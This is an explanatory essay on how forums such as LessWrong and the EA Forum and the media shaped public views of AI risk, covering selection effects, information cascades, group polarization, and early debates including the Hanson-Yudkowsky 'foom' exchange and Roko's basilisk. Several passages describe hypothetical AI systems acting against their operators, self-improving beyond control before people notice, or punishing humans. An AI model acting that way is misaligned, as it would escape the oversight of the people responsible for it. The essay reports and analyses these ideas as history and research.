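# How online communities and the media have shaped views of AI risk

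## The communities, the terms and the question

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The phrase can cover almost any harm, but the people who made it familiar mostly meant large-scale harm, up to human extinction. In the 2000s they were few, and they argued on mailing lists, a few blogs and, from 2009, the forum LessWrong. Elsewhere, the idea belonged largely to science fiction. By September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

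How much of that change did the forums cause? Some of the people who read and wrote on them went on to work in AI companies, advise governments or write books for a general public, so it is at least plausible that the forums influenced the poll results. But AI had also changed. By 2026 anyone with a phone could talk to a chatbot, and Quinnipiac released its poll after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). That news could have frightened people who had never heard of LessWrong, so the forums may have anticipated the public's concern without causing it.

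### The forums and who runs them

LessWrong is a public forum and group blog about how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, founded it, and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now runs it. Contributors write about many subjects, including history, economics and nutrition, but AI has a special place. The LessWrong team says on the site's welcome page that this is partly because the site began with Yudkowsky's writings, and partly because many members who wanted to improve the world as much as possible became convinced early that AI was "a very big deal for the future of humanity". The team also says its own motive is predominantly to make powerful AI turn out well, so the people who run and moderate the forum have a stake in its debates about AI. The site had about 4.2 million unique users in 2025, most of whom presumably only read. Those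 who answered its 2023 user survey were mostly men, mostly between 25 and 35, and worked mainly in computing, engineering and other technical fields.

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and related blogs. It is devoted to reasoning well, and it began worrying about AI early. The community also exists offline, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its boundaries are vague, so members dispute who belongs. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of the work on AI risk. Effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, so a committed effective altruist can have little interest in AI.

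The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller companion to LessWrong for research on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The LessWrong team launched it in 2018 and runs it on the same database as LessWrong, while a board that includes people from the main research organisations oversees major decisions. According to the forum's 2021 Q&A, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only about 50 to 100 people could post there without review. They worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded) and similar places, or collaborated with people who did. A job in alignment research was not enough to become a member, and the best route was to post on LessWrong until several existing members were excited by the work. Members could also promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. The founders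 preferred a forum to a journal partly because a forum publishes immediately and its users' ratings can serve as a kind of peer review.

Newcomers to the forum advanced by impressing people who already took the danger seriously, so agreement among members is weak evidence that discussion there persuaded them.

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is where effective altruists discuss their causes, including AI. It opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog and is supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*. Its outgoing head wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that it took up the time of slightly more than one and a half full-time staff, down from about five before the cuts of 2025. Engagement had been falling since a temporary rise linked to FTX, but the team stopped the decline in 2025. FTX was a cryptocurrency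 exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, and its founder was a major funder of the movement.

A psychiatrist who publishes as Scott Alexander started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. He had earlier written for LessWrong under the name Yvain, as the EA Forum's *Scott Alexander* notes. The EA Forum's entry on LessWrong lists his move to his own blog among the causes of the site's decline, which lasted until a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017. *Open Thread 413*, one of the blog's weekly discussion threads, lists an unofficial Reddit board, a chat server and meetups around the world where readers also gather, and includes an appeal for donations to Lightcone.

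Reddit consists of many thousands of boards, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. The ones about AI differ widely. Researchers and engineers have long used r/MachineLearning for technical discussion. r/singularity attracts people who expect AI to transform the world soon, and many of them are enthusiastic about it. r/ControlProblem is about how to keep advanced AI under human control. No single organisation with a view on AI risk looks after these subreddits the way Lightcone looks after LessWrong, and a regular on one may never have visited another.

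X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022, has no such boundaries. Users follow one another, and software picks much of what they see. AI researchers, company heads, forum regulars and journalists all post there and can see each other's posts, which makes X a likely place for ideas to pass from the forums to the press. This mixing also makes it hard to tell who belongs to which community. One loose group of former rationalists, for example, goes by the name "this part of Twitter".

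These communities share many members. In 2014, 31% of respondents to a survey of effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2%, as the movement found other ways to recruit. About a fifth of respondents to LessWrong's 2016 survey called themselves effective altruists. The communities still work together on projects. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, and Alexander worked on the text. Because of this overlap, the same argument appearing on LessWrong, the EA Forum and Astral Codex Ten is closer to one source than to three independent ones.

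### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. A disaster that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could eventually rebuild. AI risk is a broader term than existential risk, so someone can take AI risk very seriously while thinking extinction far-fetched.

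AI safety means both the work of preventing harm from AI systems and the research field and community that grew around that work. An engineer who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers does AI safety work in the first sense, but may have no contact with the community and no opinion about human extinction.

People in these circles often ask one another for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. The "p" stands for probability, and the term began as something of a joke. The answers sound precise, but they may not be about the same thing. One person's 10% may refer to extinction before 2100, while another's may include any catastrophe at any date, or only one that would follow if nobody changed course. Two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event and period and rest on the same assumptions.

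Accelerationists believe that AI development should go faster and that fears of catastrophe are mistaken or harmful. The best-known group formed on Twitter and called itself effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism. Its members were responding to the forums' arguments, and some knew them well. So contact with a community's ideas can produce opponents as well as converts, and a study of only the people who stayed will miss the opponents.

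The harms also differ in how they arise. People can misuse an AI system, for example to write malicious software or to plan an attack with a pathogen. A system can also do damage by acting on its own, against the wishes of whoever runs it, which was the main fear on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Other harms, such as bias in a program that screens job applicants or the loss of a job to software, are already present and require neither deliberate misuse nor a system acting on its own.

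Researchers and pollsters often mix these, which can change what a result means. Quinnipiac's question about human survival didn't specify how AI might threaten it. A respondent who pictured terrorists with a chatbot and one who pictured a system beyond anyone's control could both answer "very concerned", though only the second shared the forums' main fear. When the pollsters made people choose, more picked harm by humans using AI than harm by autonomous agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll from the same month, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. Fear for one's job may affect an answer about extinction, or a generally gloomy person may give gloomy answers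 to both questions.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether online communities shaped views of AI risk applies to three groups of people, and the answer could differ between them.

Did the forums shape their members' views? Members of a community may agree through selection, when people who already agree join, or through influence, when joining changes their minds. According to LessWrong's welcome page, many members became convinced of AI's importance years ago, but the page doesn't specify whether the site convinced them or they joined because they already thought so. The two processes can also reinforce each other, since someone may join because of a mild worry and develop a strong one there.

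The views of researchers, companies and journalists often resemble those of the online communities, but it is hard to tell whether the communities shaped them. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the British government's 2023 AI summit, said on a podcast afterwards that the kinds of risk people in China wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post, but that he did not know how much of the similarity was causal. People in China could have learned of the forums' list of risks through informal meetings between Chinese and Western specialists. Specialists in China and the West could also have drawn up similar lists because they were looking at the same technology.

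Did any of this reach the public? An idea could pass from a forum to a laboratory and go no further. It could also reach people who don't know where it came from, so a poll in which few respondents recognised the name LessWrong would not settle the question. It is also hard to say what counts as reaching someone. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Many respondents thought human extinction from AI likely, but very few named AI among their two top issues. The issue had low salience, meaning that people didn't think about it much until somebody brought it up. The forums may have helped to shape how the public answers pollsters' questions about AI risk without making the issue a priority for them.

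No single kind of evidence covers all three. Forum archives are dated, so a historian can establish who made an argument first and who replied, but they don't record people who read without posting. Interviews and fieldwork give a closer view of how members treat newcomers and dissenters, though they involve few people, usually in a few places, and rely partly on memory. Counts of posts and arguments cover thousands of texts. However, a rise in the number of posts about AI does not by itself show whether old members changed their minds, new members arrived, or there was simply more AI to write about.

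Surveys measure beliefs directly, and some include questions about what influenced people, but the choice of respondents can bias the results. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work (now Coefficient Giving), surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, and many credited LessWrong with a part in their careers. One of its own grantmakers warned that such respondents were likely to be people the forum had helped. People whom LessWrong had put off the subject were very unlikely to have been invited.

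For the later stages of the journey, news coverage shows when journalists took up the subject and whom they quoted, but not what readers thought of it. Polls record the public's opinions but seldom where those opinions came from. Experiments give the best evidence of cause, because researchers can randomly assign some people to read a message and compare them with people who didn't. But reading a message for a few minutes, or talking once with strangers, is a poor approximation of spending five years on a forum among friends, perhaps with a career at stake.

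Interpreting this evidence also requires an explanation of how discussion within a group could change its members' views. Psychologists began studying this decades before LessWrong existed, and their explanations do not all make the same predictions about who will change their mind or in which direction.

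## How discussion in a group could change what people believe

A forum can have a high share of worried members without having changed anyone's mind, because worried people may be more likely to join. For example, if 200 of a town's 1,000 people are worried about AI, and 12% of them join a forum on the subject along with 2% of the other 800, the forum has 24 worried members and 16 unworried ones. That makes 60% of the forum worried, compared with 20% of the town, even though nobody's views have changed. Most of the town's worried people (176 of the 200) never joined.

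Influence could produce the same forum. If 40 townspeople joined by chance, about 8 would be worried at first. If discussion then persuaded 16 of the others, 24 of the 40 would again be worried, and researchers who surveyed them only afterwards couldn't tell whether they had joined worried or been persuaded later. The worried share can also change when people leave. If 10 of the 16 unworried members in the first forum got bored or annoyed and quit, it would rise from 60% to 80% without anyone changing their mind. Surveys do find gaps between members and outsiders, but such a gap is weak evidence of influence unless researchers also know what the members thought before they joined and what happened to those who quit.

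Even a before-and-after record is less conclusive than it seems, because influence (or "contagion") is hard to distinguish from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. But they may also have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and both jumped because they are thrill-seekers. Or they may both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

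The roller coaster explanation is the hardest to rule out, because nobody has recorded how much either man likes thrills. Joey's jump suggests that he likes them and, since the two are friends, that Ian probably does too, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if it has no effect on him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when a hidden trait like this affects both friendship and behaviour, researchers can't separate selection from influence by observation alone unless they make strong assumptions. They give the example of a study of an instant-messaging service, which matched users on 46 characteristics to find out whether friends had led them to adopt a new product. If any other trait affected both friendship and adoption, its effect would still have been counted as influence.

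On LessWrong, the hidden trait might be a taste for abstract argument, which could lead someone to join the forum and also make her receptive to a book about AI that she would have read anyway. A fair comparison would need people with the same taste who never joined. Like the collapsing bridge, the release of ChatGPT reached all members at about the same time, and it could have changed their views without any member persuading another. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) lists homophily and shared surroundings of this sort as two problems that nearly every such study faces.

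Researchers can also mistake the effect of conversation for the effect of a personal trait. In a simulation, Shalizi and Thomas showed that a trait with no effect on people's choices can still predict them, because people with the trait know and copy one another. If programmers mostly talk to programmers, and a few of them happen to start worrying about AI, programmers will soon be more likely than other people to worry about it. A researcher might then conclude that technical knowledge makes people worry, or that a certain type of person is prone to it, even though the worry spread through conversation.

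### Information cascades

People can also come to agree because each sensibly copies those who spoke earlier. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how this can happen without any pressure to conform. It defines an informational cascade as occurring when a person who has seen what others chose does best to follow them, whatever her own information suggests.

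Suppose the members of a forum decide one after another whether AI is dangerous, and the two answers start out equally likely to be true. Each member studies the question alone, forms a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and then posts a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Members can see earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by her own impression.

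The first member posts his own impression. So does the second, because his impression either matches the first member's verdict or cancels it out, in which case he goes by his own. The third member can therefore work out what both of them thought. If they disagreed, she is in the same position as the first member. If they agreed, she follows them even when her own impression differs, because two impressions outweigh one and following them gives her a 60% chance of being right instead of 40%. Her verdict then reveals nothing about her own impression, so the fourth member knows no more than she did and follows as well, as does everyone after him.

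A cascade therefore starts as soon as one side leads by two. In each successive pair of members, the probability that both impressions are right, starting a correct cascade, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability that both are wrong, starting a wrong cascade, is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise the pair splits and the next pair begins afresh, so the probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 31%. In the original model an undecided person tosses a coin, which makes the second verdict less informative and raises the figure to about 37%.

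Adding members doesn't make a group more accurate once a cascade has begun, because the later members' impressions never become public. With 10 members a cascade has almost certainly begun, and with 10,000 the group is still wrong 31% of the time. If members instead posted their impressions openly and went with the majority, a group of seven would be wrong 29% of the time, and a group of 101 only about 2% of the time.

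An outsider therefore can't judge whether a belief is true from agreement alone, without knowing how the members came to agree. In this example, someone who finds 10,000 people in agreement learns no more than he could have learned from the first two. In the town with the forum, the 60% figure would be the same whether AI was dangerous or harmless. A cascade doesn't show that a belief is false, either. This one is right 69% of the time, and it can spread calm as easily as alarm.

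Early speakers have a lot of influence, especially if they are respected. If everyone knows that the first member's impressions are right 61% of the time and everyone else's are right 60% of the time, the second member should defer to the first, and so should the rest. The whole group then depends on one person's impression and is wrong 39% of the time, which is worse than if the first member were no better informed than the others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. Forums such as LessWrong do roughly the opposite when they give more weight to the votes of established users.

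Some members of these communities believe that deference of this kind has happened. In an EA Forum discussion, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, one member argued that Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity", which presented human extinction as nearly certain, had a large effect although it contained few substantial arguments. He couldn't imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as much impact. However, people who already knew Yudkowsky's arguments may have had less need to see them repeated. Another EA Forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suggests that members may have treated one another's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive as independent when all of them might come from the same ten or so people.

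Real forums also differ from the model in ways that should prevent cascades. Posts on LessWrong are often long and full of reasons, so readers can check the arguments instead of just counting verdicts. Many members give probabilities, and a person who says 22% after everyone else has said 20% reveals a little of her own information. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades usually don't form when answers can vary continuously like this. Overconfidence can also help, because someone who trusts his own impression too much will share it when a more modest person would not. LessWrong members have known about the problem for most of the forum's history, and its *Information Cascades* page lists a member's post on it from March 2009. But busy people skip the reasons and pass on the conclusion ("the experts are worried"), and a cascade can then start again among people who never read the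 original posts.

Cascades are also fragile because they depend on so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what would happen in a line of 1,000 people whose private impressions were right 75% of the time. Without outside evidence, the line ended in the correct cascade with a probability of 0.81. The probability rose to 0.86 if, on average, one further piece of evidence became public, and to 0.98 with ten pieces. So if a forum's consensus is a cascade, its records should show opinion following whoever spoke first, later members adding verdicts but no new information, and a modest piece of news reversing a consensus that had looked solid. A belief that survives years of contrary evidence probably has some other support, perhaps good arguments or social pressure.

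### Group polarization

A cascade brings people into line with an existing opinion, but discussion can also move a group beyond that opinion. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) describes how members of a deliberating group typically move towards a more extreme point in whatever direction they already leaned.

The research began with an experiment on risk by James Stoner in the early 1960s. He gave management students twelve problems. In one, they had to decide how likely a new company should be to succeed before a man gives up a secure job to join it. The students answered alone, discussed the problems until they agreed, and then gave their private opinions again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had chosen alone. Afterwards, 39% of the private opinions had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution, and 45% hadn't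 changed. Other researchers later found that groups that started out cautious became more cautious after discussion.

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is social comparison. People like to see themselves as, say, a little braver than average, and when they learn the average they move to stay ahead of it. Hearing the others' positions, without any discussion, produces about half of the usual shift. The other explanation is the supply of arguments. Selection has already given the forum 24 worried members and 16 unworried ones. If each contributes one new argument for their own side, a newcomer hears 24 reasons to worry and 16 not to. She may weigh each one fairly and still end up more worried than when she arrived, so discussion adds to the imbalance.

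Publishing reasons stops a cascade, but it can strengthen polarization if most of the reasons come from one side. A remedy has to supply arguments that members wouldn't have come up with themselves. Sunstein notes that groups don't systematically polarize in the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which give a mixed group of citizens prepared material on each issue. Groups split evenly between two opposed camps tend to move towards the middle. People also move less on questions they have debated for years, since they have already heard most of the arguments. On an AI forum, newcomers should therefore change their minds more than veterans.

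Polarization may be stronger online, but only when people think of themselves as members of a group. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, students discussed political questions by computer, either in separate rooms or facing each other across desks. The experimenters told some students that they were taking part as group members and others that they were taking part as individuals. Among students who couldn't see each other, the shift was the largest of any condition when they thought of themselves as a group and the smallest when they thought of themselves as individuals, so anonymity alone didn't make views more extreme. Discussion may therefore polarize a forum whose pseudonymous members call themselves rationalists more than a subreddit of strangers with nothing in common.

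Some positions may also be easier to defend than others. Mock jurors who discussed how much a company should pay in punitive damages usually settled on an amount above the median of their initial figures, even when those figures were low, and law students agreed that it was easier to argue for a larger award. If it is similarly easy to argue for taking an AI danger more seriously, discussion could make a group more worried, almost regardless of what its members believed at first. It could also make a group more optimistic if its members admire boldness, as many accelerationists do.

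To detect polarization, researchers need the same people's opinions before and after a discussion. A shift further in one direction can still be reasonable, since people who hear more good arguments for a view should become more confident in it. On simple matters of fact, groups often move towards a minority that knows the right answer, but forum members can't look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

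### Silence

All of this assumes that people say what they think. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people in a group to say which of three lines matched another in length. The other members were secretly working for him, and in some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People made mistakes less than 1% of the time on their own, but they went along with the group's error in 36.8% of these trials. Some told Asch they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. But errors fell sharply when people could answer in private, so others had evidently known the right answer and not said it. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by three-quarters, even against a large majority.

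The people in Asch's groups didn't give each other reasons for their answers. Doing so would probably have weakened the effect, since it is hard to argue that a short line is long. But in a real debate a sceptic can also stay silent for fear of looking foolish, and the next sceptic then sees one fewer ally. Sunstein calls this a reputational cascade. It can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think because so many are hiding it. The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport used the term in a 1931 book on students' attitudes. If 12 of the 16 unworried members of the imaginary forum said nothing, a visitor would see 24 worried people and 4 unworried ones, and would think 86% of the forum was worried when the true share was 60%.

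People who are worried about AI can also keep quiet about it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggested reasons why computer scientists had written so little about existential risk from AI. One was that science fiction had popularised the idea and the press relied on the same sensational images, which deterred some academics. Critch and Krueger, both AI researchers who wanted more work on the subject, offered this as a possible explanation and did not measure it. If they were right, worried academics may have kept quiet in university departments in the same years that sceptics kept quiet on LessWrong. This would have made each community look more united than it was, and made the difference between their views look larger.

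Anonymous surveys are the best way to find out whether people in a group are hiding their opinions. They are if they answer differently in private than in public, or guess badly at what their colleagues believe. A forum can also make dissent easier by rewarding good criticism with votes, prizes or respect. Asch's result suggests that even one open dissenter would encourage others. Historians can do less about hidden opinions, because an archive contains only what people were willing to post.

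### Agendas, frames and amplified risks

Most of the public never took part in these discussions, so the discussions could influence them only through other people, usually journalists. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and found that their answers closely matched the issues that dominated the news. Their 1972 paper called this agenda-setting, meaning that the media affect which subjects people consider important, whatever people then think about them. The low salience of AI in The Argument's survey reflected how important people considered the subject, not their opinions about it. If agenda-setting is at work, the share of people who name AI as an important problem should rise after coverage does, but a dramatic event can cause both increases.

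Framing concerns what people think about once they have turned to a subject. The political scientist Robert Entman defined it in 1993 as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. Given the same facts, a journalist can describe a new model as a triumph of engineering, a threat to office jobs, a move in a race with China or a step towards machines that nobody controls. Researchers can test for framing effects by randomly assigning readers to different versions. The effect should be weaker on people who see competing frames or already know the subject well.

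In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to combine such processes to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public alarm, while others that experts consider serious cause little. They called their account the social amplification of risk. In it, news of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and groups of friends, each of whom can make it seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has consequences, such as lost sales, new laws or distrust of an entire industry, which can spread far beyond the original hazard.

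In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit boards, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Drawing on earlier research, they describe how members of such communities compare and confirm one another's experiences until separate incidents become a shared story about a risk. But the study had no comparison group of people who had similar experiences and never posted about them, so it can't show whether the boards made members more afraid or frightened people sought out the boards.

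The idea of amplification also works less well for AI than for the hazards Kasperson and colleagues had in mind. After a chemical leak, researchers can compare the public's alarm with the number of injuries. There is no such count for human extinction, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to near certainty. Anyone who calls the public's concern amplified is therefore assuming a particular level of danger. Researchers can still check whether a particular claim became stronger, or lost its qualifications, as it moved from a technical paper to a forum post to a headline.

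## What forum archives show about AI risk before ChatGPT

People had been arguing about AI risk in writing for more than twenty years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of what they wrote is still online. Historians can sometimes tell who paid attention, because readers replied, gave money or repeated the argument elsewhere.

### The mailing lists

In the 1990s, much of the discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond their present limits. Many of them looked forward to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky did too, and in 1996, when he was 17, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity". The singularity meant the point at which minds smarter than ours would begin to transform the world. His own mailing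 list, SL4, carried its first email in February 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. That July he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute originally planned to build a superintelligence soon.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had once expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and then do it. His earlier messages suggest that he began to worry about safety well before he stopped wanting to hurry AI's development. Around October 2000 he told the Extropians about a disagreement with Ben Goertzel, an AI developer. Goertzel expected a benevolent AI to grow slowly within the human economy, and Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the change would be very rapid, or at least that they should prepare for that. In April 2001 Yudkowsky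 sent the community a draft on "Friendly" AI, his term for AI that would benefit people, for comment before its official release. The finished text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), described how to design such a mind and how its psychology might differ from a human's.

That same spring, in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that slowing AI down would increase the risk, partly because rogue groups might then develop it in secret. This was two decades before he became famous for demanding a worldwide halt. He also accused the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for an end to AI research, of treating a 60% risk of catastrophe and a 20% risk as equally disastrous.

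Not everyone on the lists agreed with him. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI. In 2003 he wrote that the Institute and most members of SL4 wanted it unregulated. The Institute asked him to draft a regulation, and he did. But in his *SIAI critique*, he also accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process.

They also disagreed about how to give a machine good values. Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise expressions of human happiness and to value what they recognised. Yudkowsky objected in a book chapter that a powerful machine trained on smiling faces might fill space with tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard disputed this, and in June 2006 they argued about it on SL4 and three other lists. Yudkowsky said that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked on Hibbard because Hibbard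 had published his. Later in the exchange, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had not shown any general problem with learning from examples and rewards.

The audience was probably small, and many people must have received the same message several times. But a few outsiders paid attention, including the journalist Declan McCullagh, who circulated news of the Institute's guidelines on Politech, his mailing list about politics and technology. Yudkowsky told him that he did not necessarily expect to succeed, and was only doing what gave the best chance of it.

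### Overcoming Bias and the debate of 2008

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how people on SL4 reasoned. He tried to teach them probability theory, failed, and went largely quiet to work on AI safety. When this work went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought future safety researchers would need. In November 2006 he found a place to do so on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson had just started. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was also listed as an early contributor.

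Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays there, which readers call the Sequences. They are mostly about probability, mistakes in reasoning, science and ethics, but he expected them to affect what readers thought about AI. In December 2008 he asked readers to compare how "lawful" intelligence seemed to them with how lawful it had seemed before they began reading the blog. If the wiki's account is right, readers who came to learn about reasoning were also reading essays intended to produce AI safety researchers.

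That November and December, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how quickly an AI could improve itself. They called a sudden, explosive improvement "foom". MIRI later collected the posts in a 730-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would differ from natural selection and human science because it would improve the thing doing the improving. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not make natural selection work any better. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but they still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If it is pushed at a constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected that an AI would get almost nowhere below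 some threshold of ability, and that its ability would explode above that threshold.

A simple example shows how such a threshold could exist. Suppose programmers make 10 improvements to an AI, and each improvement enables it to find another 0.8 on average. It finds 8 more, then 6.4, then 5.1, and the total never exceeds 50. If each improvement leads to 1.1 more, the total keeps growing until the AI runs out of hardware or good ideas. A slightly better AI could therefore end up far more capable. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few deep insights might build an AI that crosses the threshold, and in a live debate in 2011 he described this with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement."

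Hanson doubted that a small team could outpace the rest of the world. He imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to make better tools until it could take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team used its own tools to improve its tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow far faster, but the people who started first did not end up owning everything, because others copied and traded with them.

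The two men also disagreed about how fast the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would have to improve. Hanson thought the scenario required about sixty doublings of the AI's capability in roughly a week, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might need some years to reach the critical point, and that even a two-year explosion would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson said that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unheard-of.

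Hanson tried to test the theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement mattered most, the greatest accelerations should have followed inventions such as writing and science. But he argued that writing had done little for early farming. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought to derive such a prediction, and thought the history was too complicated to derive one. Near the end, Hanson complained that there was "just not much there" at the core of the argument.

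According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of blog readers followed the debate, including Scott Alexander, who had discovered the community a few months earlier. After the book came out, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom summarised it on his blog (2013). A writer for the economics site Econlib sided with Hanson on gradual change, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

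The Econlib writer noticed that hardly anyone in the debate argued that very powerful machines would never come, which regular readers could easily miss. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and both gave good reasons. But Hanson said in 2011 that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem, so a reader could take Hanson's side throughout and still finish more worried about AI than before.

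### LessWrong and Roko's basilisk

LessWrong opened in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's old posts and some users from SL4. At first the site barred discussion of the Institute and Friendly AI, so newcomers found a forum about reasoning. Others arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction Yudkowsky began in 2010. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, four named the story.

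On 23 July 2010 a member called Roko described an AI that is good for humanity overall but punishes people who knew that it might exist and did nothing to help create it. People who foresee the punishment have a reason to help now, and their help would bring the AI into being sooner. The argument drew on a decision theory Yudkowsky had developed. The argument also implied that the post was dangerous to read, because the AI would punish only people who had heard of the idea. A colleague of Yudkowsky's later said that Roko had meant this as an argument against building such an AI.

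Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. He did not believe the argument, because the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment once it existed, and people could not know enough about a future AI for the blackmail to work. But Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky feared that another version of it might be sound. He treated the idea as a possible information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

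The ban made the story famous. Critics of LessWrong kept a copy of the post on another site, and outsiders could say that the rationalists had found an idea too frightening to discuss. Members could not properly rebut this on their own forum. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Celebrity news spread the story further in 2018, after Elon Musk and the singer Grimes bonded over a joke about the basilisk.

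Gwern, a prominent member, wrote that few people on LessWrong took the basilisk seriously, and that the outsiders who confidently described its victims didn't know any. Nobody counted how many members took it seriously, but ideas of this kind deeply affected at least one reader. Ziz LaSota, who later became estranged from the community, wrote that she came to believe hostile AIs would torture her for trying to save the world. Still, many people probably first heard of LessWrong through an argument that its founder rejected and most of its members seem to have ignored. Outsiders had picked the argument because it was strange, so someone who judged the forum's views by its most famous post would get them badly wrong.

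### Karnofsky's critique

A more ordinary challenge came from Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell with a colleague. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) had already called the risks from AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at them, but it had not considered the Singularity Institute a good place to donate. Karnofsky explained why on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which he published only on LessWrong because he believed that everyone who would be interested would see it there.

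He began with the Institute's plan to work out in theory how to make a powerful AI Friendly. Even if 100 of the world's most qualified people checked the design, he thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90%, because nobody could have tried it out first and complex plans usually fail without feedback. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still published security proofs that turned out to be wrong.

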